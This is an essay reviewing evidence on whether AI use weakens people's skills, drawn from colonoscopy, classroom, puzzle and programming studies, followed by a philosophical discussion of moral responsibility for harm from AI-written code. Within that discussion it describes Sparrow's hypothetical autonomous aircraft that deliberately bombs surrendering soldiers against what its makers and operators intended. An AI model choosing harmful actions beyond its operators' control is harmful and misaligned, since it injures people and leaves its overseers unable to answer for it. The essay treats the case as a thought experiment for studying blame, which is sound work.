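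All three groups got better at the puzzles. The group without AI improved by 1.95 correct placements per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with easy help slowing learning. However, the difference between cheap help and no AI passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10), which would be passed about one time in ten by chance alone. The groups were equally accurate at the end and differed most clearly in speed. The cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI and 87 for the expensive-help group.

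Wu and colleagues also estimated how much each person's underlying ability had changed, adjusting for their starting ability. People who spent a larger share of the middle period working before they asked for help, or without asking at all, improved more. The estimated effect was 0.125, with a 95% interval that barely excludes zero (0.002 to 0.246). The number of requests was unrelated to improvement. If this holds up, someone can ask an AI for help often and still learn, as long as they try each problem first. But people chose how long to try, so the result may again reflect other differences between them.

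AI can also improve what people can do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a supervised trial of 211 students by Contractor and Reyes. Access to an assistant raised students' later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

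### Experienced doctors and missed growths

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can help by drawing a box around anything suspicious on the screen.

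*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of this question by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial, after which doctors used it in some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of 28 years and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

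If AI caused this, patients were worse off whenever a doctor who had started using AI worked without it, which is alarming. But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Rosenbluth reports in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the doctors did about twice as many colonoscopies after AI was introduced, so they may have paid less attention to each. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the season and the mix of patients could have contributed.

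The share of women among the patients fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate, because doctors find adenomas more often in men. A more serious concern is that the centres may not have chosen at random who was examined without AI in the later period, which Zhou notes is unclear. If staff sent the more worrying cases to the rooms with AI, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

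The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. There were too few to rule out a modest change, but the drop seems to have been mainly in less dangerous growths.

Doctors with decades of experience are also unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like, especially as they were still doing examinations without AI. They may instead have begun to search differently. An earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when an AI was marking growths. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's marks may keep searching less widely when they work without it.

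### Later studies of colonoscopy

A larger Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues didn't find a decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and weaker ones stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but points out that the study took place at a single centre and its research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors also tend to improve over three years with or without AI, which could hide a small loss of skill.

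*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial designed to look for deskilling. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

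| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Neither group got significantly worse after using AI. The less experienced doctors found significantly more adenomas while using it. Their detection rate afterwards looked higher than at the start, but the difference almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31%. The Norwegian results are consistent with a fall of up to about 24% among experienced doctors and 21% among less experienced ones, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely.

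The Norwegian study doesn't refute the Polish one, because its doctors had stopped using AI by the final measurement, while the Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. That fits the idea that doctors search less widely while they are used to the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have been at little risk of deskilling, since the AI didn't help them and they may have largely ignored it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

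Even a temporary lapse in searching matters for oversight, because a doctor can catch an adenoma that the AI misses only by looking outside its boxes, and the AI may weaken that habit. None of these studies measured how often doctors catch such misses while the AI is running, which would be the most direct test of whether they can still judge its work.

Many professionals are worried all the same. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 doctors with access to colonoscopy AI, only a quarter of whom worried about overreliance. Neither survey can show whether skills have declined.

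### Why data on AI use can't settle the question

Fan argues that AI companies' records of millions of conversations can't show whether people are gaining or losing skill, because they contain what a person did with the AI, such as a finished program, and not what the person could do without it. She writes the change in skill as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is someone's unassisted ability before a period of using AI and K₁ is their unassisted ability afterwards.

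Suppose an engineer who has built three payment systems and a new engineer ask an AI for the same piece of payment code, get the same reply and put it into use. The experienced engineer sees at a glance that the code is sound, while the new one learns nothing from it, but their logs are identical and so don't show this difference.

Fan calls this the stock-formation gap. Current data describe how people use the existing stock of expertise, but contain almost no evidence about whether new expertise is forming. The data also come mostly from skilled work. Fan compared AI use across 670 American occupations and found that average exposure was 12–13% in those that require at least a bachelor's degree and below 1% in those that require little preparation. Even for skilled workers, the records don't show who is learning something new, as the developers in the Trio experiment were.

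Records from Anthropic class about 57% of use as "augmentation", where a person works with the AI, and 43% as "automation", where the AI does the task. This split offers little reassurance about skills, because the people who kept asking the assistant to fix their Trio code had the lowest scores, and they would probably look like active collaborators.

The quality of someone's work with AI is also a poor guide to their own skill. Wu and colleagues tried to predict people's final puzzle performance from their performance in the middle period. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for people who hadn't. A manager who judges engineers by what they produce with AI is likely to overestimate their skill in the same way.

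Fan proposes closing the gap by linking people's usage records, with their consent, to later tests without AI that include new problems, which she estimates would take thousands of participants. Competitive programming sites already come close to this setup because they rate their users. Fan cites Yao's study of one such site, where signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller skill gains for people who used it as a substitute for their own work, but not for people who used it as a complement. She concludes that nobody has shown that AI is eroding skills across the population, and that current data are not sufficient to show it.

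### Which skills are worth keeping?

Losing a skill isn't always bad. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, pointed out to Rosenbluth that the stethoscope made older ways of examining the heart and lungs obsolete, and few people mind. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, replied that AI is different because people need to supervise it over the long term. Someone has to notice if an algorithm's performance gets worse as the world changes.

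Ahmad's point suggests that people need to keep the skills that let them notice when an AI is wrong, and can let others go. Shen and Tamkin similarly expect that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less to programmers than reading code, debugging it and understanding its design. An engineer who reviews payment code could safely forget a good deal of syntax but would still need to know how double charges happen.

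### Keeping people in practice

The obvious way to keep a skill is to use it. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators of automated plants take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She noted, though, that operators can't use a simulator to rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. Rosenbluth notes that airline pilots get special training to keep their skills sharp now that planes have autopilot. After the Polish study, experts quoted by The Decoder called for doctors to practise regularly without AI.

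The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence for this remedy. The Polish doctors were doing many examinations without AI, and their detection rate in those fell. If the AI caused the fall, mixing assisted and unassisted work was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also did both kinds of examination, but their unassisted performance held up or improved. It may matter whether doctors treat the unassisted examinations as practice and find out how well they did, but these studies didn't test that.

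AI-free work is also hard to enforce. In an early pilot for the Trio experiment, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by switching to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens, but few employers would want to record their staff all day. A short, supervised session is more realistic. An engineering team could spend an hour a week finding bugs planted in its code without using AI, which would train the skill that suffered most in the experiment.

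Medical organisations have put more emphasis on measurement. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, recommends that doctors be competent in standard endoscopy and that hospitals keep monitoring performance as they introduce AI. Zhou describes a programme at her hospital, Stanford, that tracks each doctor's detection rate and inspection time and helps those with lower rates to improve.

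Monitoring can reveal a large decline but not a small one. If a doctor finds adenomas in 30% of examinations, chance alone will typically move the rate by six or seven percentage points between one batch of 100 and the next, which is as large as the whole drop in Poland. To detect such a change reliably, a hospital would need many hundreds of examinations per doctor. It could instead pool its doctors' results, but it would then miss the individuals who are getting worse.

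Employers can control when trainees get AI and what it does for them. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital system, examines every AI tool before trainees can use it. This is sensible, since the same tool may save an expert time but deprive a trainee of practice. But simply keeping AI from beginners could harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors were the ones who found more growths with AI, so they would have missed more if they had practised without it.

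Software companies also offer learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, which are meant to build understanding as well as produce answers. Fan looked for evaluations of whether people learn more with any such mode now in use and found none up to mid-2026. She does describe some evidence for the underlying idea, from a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 adults practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. The participants did the work and the AI checked it, which is the reverse of what now happens in code review.

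The logic puzzle results suggest a less demanding option. People who had to pay about three cents for each AI request finished with about the same speed and accuracy as people who had no AI. Instead of charging trainees, a company could set the assistant to wait until they had made their own attempt, or to give a hint before the answer.

These measures assume that companies still hire people to train. Junior staff have traditionally learned by doing simple tasks that a senior colleague corrects, and these tasks are among the easiest to give to AI. Fan cites early studies which found that firms adopting AI have reduced junior hiring. Each firm has a reason to do this, because training is expensive and a trained engineer can leave for a competitor. But if most firms do it, they will eventually run short of senior engineers who can judge what the AI produces.

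## Can teaching keep students thinking when AI can do the assignment?

Teachers set homework and essays partly to make students practise and partly to find out what they have learned. Both purposes depend on students doing some thinking to produce good work. A chatbot can now write the essay or solve the problems in a minute, so teachers can tell much less about a student from the finished work.

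Higher homework scores can mislead a teacher into thinking a class is improving. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Homework time dropped from 64 to 45 minutes, according to The Decoder.

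Students chose when to start using AI, so some of the fall may have another cause. For example, a student who was losing interest in school might both turn to AI and study less. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) notes that the losses were concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on it as other students did just as well in exams. Skipping the work could explain this pattern, but so could lost interest. Randomised trials can separate these explanations.

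### Hints and answers in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

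The groups differed only in how they practiced. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had a plain GPT-4 chatbot that behaved much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor built on the same model, with instructions to give hints rather than the full answer. Teachers had also given this tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The table gives average scores out of 100, calculated from the effects reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

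| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor limited to hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot improved practice scores by 48% and reduced exam scores by 17%. The exam drop was only about five points out of 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The hint tutor avoided nearly all of this loss but didn't raise exam scores, even though students who used it scored more than twice as high in practice as those without AI.

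Bastani and colleagues conclude that the loss came mainly from students asking the chatbot for answers instead of working them out. The chatbot's mistakes probably don't explain it. When the researchers asked the chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, but students did not do clearly worse on exam problems if it tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem. If they are right, better AI won't solve the problem. Current models rarely get school maths wrong, which gives students even less reason to work through the answers themselves.

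The trial can't show how much the hints mattered, because the hint tutor also had the correct solutions and the plain chatbot didn't. It also didn't measure how much either group remembered later, because the exam came straight after the practice. Still, students in both groups misjudged how they had done. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint tutor thought they had done better than they had.

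### A surprise test after 45 days

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui looked at longer-term memory. He asked 120 business students at a Brazilian university to spend two weeks preparing a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT, and the other half could not use AI. About 45 days later, the students took a surprise test. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% of the questions right and the others got 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

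The ChatGPT group had spent an average of 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group. When Barcaui adjusted for time spent, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 6.5. So much of the harm probably came from students stopping sooner.

I would not put much weight on the exact size of the effect.

Only 85 of the 120 students took the final test, and nobody checked whether the students told not to use AI had complied. Each student prepared and presented only one topic, but the test covered all of them. There was also no test at the start of the 45 days, so the ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with and then forgotten at the normal rate.

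### Trials in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes's own trial, in which students who had used AI did better on tests taken without it, even a week later, seems to contradict these results. One difference is that their students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, and most used the full time whether or not they had AI.

A few students had the AI write their essays, which were much better than those of students without AI. But when they wrote alone a week later, they had no advantage. The group probably had fewer than ten students, so this is weak evidence by itself, though it fits the Turkish result.

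AI therefore seems to help students who study for as long as they would have anyway and use it to understand the material. It does harm when it lets them stop early, as in Brazil, or spend the time copying, as in Turkey. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. This average obscures differences between the experiments, some of which tested carefully designed tutors and others ordinary chatbots.

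Most of these trials used models that are now at least two years old. *StudentBench* (2026) is more up to date. In summer 2026, it randomly assigned students to an AI or a human tutor for material from the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. The AI tutors planned the lessons, wrote the problems and taught the students. The two kinds of tutoring produced equivalent gains, but the study excluded sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs. The result therefore applies to students who are trying to learn, and many students doing homework aren't.

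The largest trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), involved 42 instructors and 7,200 students in ordinary courses between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Instructors designed their own uses of AI, such as coaches that asked questions, practice exams and role-plays with simulated clients. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would start using AI this way at once and which would wait a term. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 61% of it.

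Students in the waiting classes could still use ordinary chatbots, so the trial compares designed AI with whatever students do on their own, which is the choice most universities now face. The gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half a standard deviation. The instructors had volunteered and knew which group they were in, so some of the gain may have come from their enthusiasm.

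### Tutors that withhold answers

Most instructors in that trial required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. The trial was too small to show whether this requirement caused the gains. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered students towards learning from the same AI tool instead of copying from it. The steering raised later test scores in four of them. In one of the other two, a tutor with built-in guidance did no better than ChatGPT.

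Building such a tutor takes work. The Turkish teachers had to supply solutions and typical errors for each problem, and one instructor told Li and colleagues that his AI kept giving away answers even after several rewrites of its instructions. A bigger difficulty is that students can open another chatbot that gives them the answer. In the Turkish trial, two staff members watched each class to prevent this. At home, students can also ignore the tutor. After a two-year trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee schools, Oreopoulos and Low concluded in *One Click Away* (2026) that the main obstacle seemed to be getting students to use it.

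Advice is much cheaper than a new tutor. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, gave about 300 econometrics students in Chile an assistant based on their course materials. Messages encouraging them to use it had no detectable effect on their midterm results. Before the final exam, he sent a random half of them three emails on how to use it as a tutor, with prompts for practice questions and step-by-step feedback. The emails raised their exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. That is a large effect for three emails, and the experiment needs to be replicated. In another experiment that Contractor and Reyes describe, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't improve their exam scores.

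### Writing first, AI second

A teacher can also let students use AI only after they have produced something themselves. The student writes a draft, asks the AI to criticise it and then revises. This takes little extra work, but the first draft has to be the student's own, so students may have to write it in class.

There is less evidence for this idea than its popularity suggests. The successful trial of empathy training that Fan describes didn't test whether the order mattered. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) did test this in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, and the result surprised them. They gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could use an AI tutor throughout, and a third had to read for ten minutes before the tutor became available.

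On a test without AI, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor did not score significantly higher than the text-only group. The difference between the two AI groups could be chance (p = 0.066), but it is contrary to what the researchers predicted. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions when the tutor became available, while the others asked questions as they went along.

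Reading for ten minutes is different from attempting a problem, and the students who waited also had less time with the tutor. The trial is therefore a reason to doubt fixed delays, but it is weaker evidence about asking students to write a draft first.

### Marking drafts and process

Some teachers now assess how a piece of work developed by reading notes, drafts or a portfolio built up over a term. A student who thought about an essay will usually have abandoned some ideas, and the drafts may show this. But this gives the teacher more to read, and an AI can produce convincing early drafts as easily as a final one.

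Records of how students work are most useful when students have no reason to fake them. Some instructors in Li and colleagues' study read students' conversations with the AI to see where the students were getting stuck, which helped the instructors teach. If those conversations counted towards a grade, students could get answers from a different chatbot and have a respectable conversation for the teacher to read. Records of how long students in China spent on homework seem to have been informative too, but a student can easily inflate that time by leaving a page open for an hour.

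### Oral examinations

An oral examination requires a student to explain their work and answer questions they haven't seen in advance. This tests understanding more directly than an essay does, because the examiner can ask why a step is there or what would happen if an assumption changed. The comprehension audits proposed for engineers and the explanation videos that some academic conferences now require use the same idea.

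Examining 200 students orally for 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours. But marking 200 essays carefully might take nearly as long, so oral exams add less time if they replace some of the marking. Other problems are harder to avoid. Nervous students may do worse than they should, examiners may favour confident speakers, and students examined early can tell others what to expect.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that a 2026 committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recommended oral exams, along with supervised exams and portfolios. The case for oral exams rests mainly on judgments like the committee's. None of the trials above tested whether students who expect an oral exam think harder about their work during the term. Getting them to do so would be a better reason to use oral exams than catching students out.

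### Supervised tests without AI

Supervised exams are the cheapest reliable way to measure unassisted performance in a large class. They need rooms, staff and sometimes locked-down computers, and they can test only what people can do in a few hours. Even with close supervision, Fischer and colleagues caught two participants with the AI tutor or the textbook still open during the test.

The MIT committee suggests allowing unrestricted AI on assignments in courses where the main assessment bans it. It hopes students will practise properly because they know they will be assessed without AI. But the Chinese students sat closed-book exams every month, and their scores fell anyway. The Turkish students also knew the exam counted towards their grade.

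Students may not realise that they are learning less. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had worked without AI thought using it would have added about 25 percentage points to their score on the later test, but the real gain was about four. Short tests early in a course could correct such beliefs while students still have time to study differently.

### Do AI-free contests pick out the people who practised?

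Yao asks whether tests taken without AI can also distinguish people who used AI to practise from those who used it to avoid practice. He studied 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Programmers use the website to solve practice problems and compete for ratings, and they can practise with AI. Some of the users also reached the finals of two international programming contests held in person, under supervision and without AI.

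Codeforces doesn't record AI use, so Yao looked for signs of it in users' habits. He expected people who get code from an AI to solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall and make fewer quick corrections. Among users he couldn't link to the finals, those who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points after the release of ChatGPT, compared with an average gain of about 300. Among finalists, he found no clear relationship.

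He then looked at finalists in one of the contests, which was for university teams. Among those who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived, finalists with a one-standard-deviation larger shift towards the pattern solved about 0.16 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8 solved. Yao interprets this to mean that the qualifying rounds had removed people who used AI in place of practice, and that the remaining users had learned from it.

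This is plausible, but the evidence is fragile. The pattern may have little to do with AI. Users who joined before and after the first AI coding tools looked the same at the same stage of their careers, and the newer users' advantage at the first attempt was largest on fairly hard problems rather than the easy ones that AI handles best. The positive result comes from only 67 people, who were scored in teams of three. When Yao included less active users, the pattern predicted smaller rating gains among finalists as well.

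The contests pick out people who can program without AI, but we can only guess whether they pick out people who used AI well. Either way, selecting people doesn't teach them. Yao makes a similar point, that a gate restores the signal that someone has a skill but doesn't restore the skill itself.

His results also give a reason for caution about grading students on how they work. The same habits went with slower progress in one group and slightly better scores in another, so a teacher couldn't tell from the practice record alone which group a student belonged to.

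### What should students learn to do?

Teachers who agree on all this evidence can still disagree about what education is for. One view is that students should first learn to do the work alone, because they can't judge an AI's answer to a problem they don't understand. If that's right, people with a solid foundation should gain more from AI later. Yao describes supporting evidence from a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. After working with AI, senior lawyers did better than a control group on a task without it, but junior lawyers on average did not. In the Berlin trial, however, students who knew less at the start gained more from the tutor. If students who had used AI from the beginning became just as good at finding its mistakes as those who first learned to work alone, that would be strong evidence against this view.

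Another view is that students should learn to supervise AI from the start, since many of them will do that work. They would practise giving clear instructions, checking the output and deciding when to reject it. If this view is right, practice in checking should carry over to new kinds of error, even for students who couldn't do the whole task themselves. The case for this approach would be weak if students caught only the errors they had trained on, or if skill at doing the task without AI explained nearly all of the differences between good and bad supervisors.

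Universities could test these two views by giving one group of students a term of unaided practice and another the same number of hours supervising AI, then asking both groups to review AI work with subtle planted errors. The hint-tutor trials can't show which view is right, because they measure whether students can solve problems, not whether they can oversee an AI that solves them.

David Deming, an economist and the dean of Harvard College, would change the goal more fundamentally. In a conversation with Yascha Mounk, he says that universities first existed to preserve scarce knowledge; Harvard's founding gift, for example, included 400 books. As books became common, universities organised themselves around experts. Now that AI is making expertise cheaper, he thinks universities should concentrate on what people can learn only in a community, including habits of mind and virtues such as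 integrity and fairness.

Deming isn't proposing to get rid of experts or research. He thinks nobody understands a concept well until they can explain it to someone who knows less, which is a good argument for discussion and oral examinations. A community might also motivate students. Those who ignore an AI tutor may still prepare for a seminar if their classmates will notice that they haven't.

His view predicts that students who learn together will develop habits and virtues that students working alone with an AI will not. It would be much weaker if the students working alone proved equally honest, fair and willing to do difficult work. These qualities are hard to measure, and the dean of a residential college has an interest in believing that residence matters. Even if he is right, a fair-minded graduate who can't read code will not find the fault in a payment system, so universities would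 still have to decide how much to teach students to do without AI.

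## Who is morally responsible for work that nobody fully understood?

Better teaching would help more engineers find a fault in a payment system, but some AI-written code may be too complex for anyone at a company to understand. If that code harms customers, it isn't obvious that anyone deserves blame.

Two hypothetical engineers at similar companies each approve a change to payment code that later turns out to charge customers twice. The first skims 4,000 lines for ten minutes and approves them. The second receives a more difficult change. She reads it for a week and asks her colleagues for help, but none of them can work out everything it does. The code passes its tests, her manager wants to release it, and she approves it.

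Most people would blame the first engineer at least a little. The second case is harder, and philosophers were arguing about similar cases long before AI could write useful software.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Responsibility for a machine usually passes from its maker to its user. Matthias (2004) explains in *The responsibility gap* that users learn from a manual or common knowledge how the machine will behave, and accept responsibility for the results when they then operate it. Someone who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in the ordinary way, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

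Matthias argued that this arrangement fails for machines that learn. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. The wait doesn't show that the lift is defective, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

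The argument can take the following form:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could foresee the outcome.
2. The makers of a learning system lack this control and foresight.
3. The users of the system lack them too.
4. The system itself cannot bear blame.
5. Nobody else is a suitable candidate.
6. Therefore, when such a system causes harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

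The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics must reject one of them or explain why the conclusion doesn't matter. Matthias thought society had to give up such machines or face the gap, and that giving them up was unrealistic.

The argument needs some adjustment to fit the payment code, because the lift kept learning after it was installed, whereas the code stays as it was when the engineer approved it, and she could in principle read every line. But Matthias also discussed programs that write other programs. He thought they put machine-generated code between programmers and their product, and that the programmers don't know this code in detail and can't check it for errors.

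Matthias considered the obvious remedy of having an expert verify the machine's work, using the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. He argued that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. This argument doesn't fully apply to code review, because a company can use AI to write code faster than engineers do and still employ an engineer to check the result. However, the more she has to check, the closer she comes to the position Matthias described.

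### Why not blame the machine?

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) defends the fourth premise in most detail. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom we should try for the war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. The more the aircraft learns from experience, the less its choices reflect their work. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

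The officer who sent the aircraft seems a better candidate, since officers who fire artillery accept the risk that some shells will miss. But a shell doesn't choose its target. Sparrow thinks that if the aircraft really does choose its own, it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for a choice he or she didn't control.

That leaves the machine, but Sparrow argues that blaming it would make sense only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires a being that can suffer in a way that might move us to pity. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this part of the argument. For now, though, a company that deletes a faulty AI agent is making a repair, and few customers would feel that justice had been done. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to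 take full responsibility for what they do.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. This conclusion doesn't carry over to payment software. A company can refund a double charge, and we let businesses take many small risks without insisting that someone be to blame whenever something goes wrong.

Sparrow's remarks on human approval are more relevant to code review. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but the decision depends heavily on the marking. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the marking is wrong. An engineer who approves a change after reading an AI's summary of it is in much the same position, although she usually has more time to check the change herself.

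### Payment, punishment and explanation

Customers who were charged twice may want several things, and a company can provide some of them even if nobody is to blame. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, points out that the law can make a company pay for any harm its machines cause, or pay victims from an insurance fund.

Danaher thinks a different gap, which he calls the retribution gap, is harder to fill. People who suffer harm tend to look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits among the robots and their makers. But the robots lack the capacities that blame requires, and the makers will often have done nothing that deserves punishment, which Danaher thinks takes at least recklessness or gross negligence. He predicts that the desire to punish will go unmet, but he doesn't present this as an objection to robots.

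Whether that is a moral problem depends on whether the desire to punish deserves respect. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that it may not, because the origins of the intuitions behind it give us reason to doubt them. If that's right, courts and companies still have to manage the unmet desire, but nobody has suffered an injustice. The desire is probably weak in the payment case anyway, since most customers want their money back and some assurance that it won't happen again.

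That assurance requires an explanation, which is a separate matter from punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that philosophers have run several problems together:

- A culpability gap is the one Matthias described, where nobody meets the conditions for blame.
- A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain what they did and why, such as a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis. This is a gap in answerability.
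- A public accountability gap arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency, perhaps because a private contractor built its software.
- An active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when people don't recognise their duty to prevent it or lack the ability or motivation to do so.

One of these gaps can occur without the others. The engineer who skimmed is plausibly to blame, so her case has no culpability gap. But she can't explain why the code charged people twice, so there is an answerability gap until someone investigates. The careful engineer may be blameless and equally unable to explain the fault. If both companies' managers assumed that reviewers would catch any problem, while the reviewers assumed that the tests would, there was a gap in active responsibility from the start.

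Bau, who works in AI research, thinks people should keep this last kind of responsibility however capable AI becomes, because the role of humans is to care what happens (*What it Means to be Human*, 2025). This view is attractive, but the careful engineer did care, and it didn't help her find the fault.

### Tracing fault to an earlier decision

People can be to blame for harm they couldn't prevent at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to brake soon enough, but he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander who sends a weapon on a mission knowing that it is unpredictable can be to blame for the civilians it kills.

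Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, uses this kind of reasoning to reject the third premise. He borrows a distinction between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which is partial or indirect. Matthias seems to assume that blame requires strong control. But we blame people for what their employees, dogs and fires do, though they rarely have strong control over them. People who decide to use an AI system often have weak control over it, and if that is enough, they can be responsible for what it does.

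The same goes for foresight. Neither engineer could have predicted the particular fault, but both knew that payment code sometimes has serious faults. Matthias anticipated and rejected this response. He wrote that knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help settle who is responsible for them.

This seems wrong, at least for organisations. Suppose one in 1,000 changes contains a serious fault that reviewers miss, and a company releases 5,000 changes a year. An engineer who approves one change runs a 0.1% risk of causing serious harm. The company should expect about five serious faults a year, and if the faults are independent, it has a better than 99% chance of at least one. The company can't predict which changes will be faulty, but we blame a factory owner who removes the guards from the machines even though the owner can't predict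 which worker will lose a finger.

However, someone can foresee a risk and take it without being at fault. Surgeons, for example, know that some of their patients will die. Khomkhunsorn accepts that people are blameless for harm they didn't intend and couldn't have controlled, as long as they weren't negligent or reckless. His example is an attentive driver, within the speed limit, who hits a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road.

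The careful engineer isn't quite like this driver, because she had a week to think and could have refused. Whether she was negligent depends mainly on what else she could have done. Without understanding the code, she could have released it to 1% of customers first, or asked for a separate program that holds any second, identical charge until someone confirms it. If these precautions were easy and she didn't think of them, she may be somewhat to blame even though she couldn't have understood the code.

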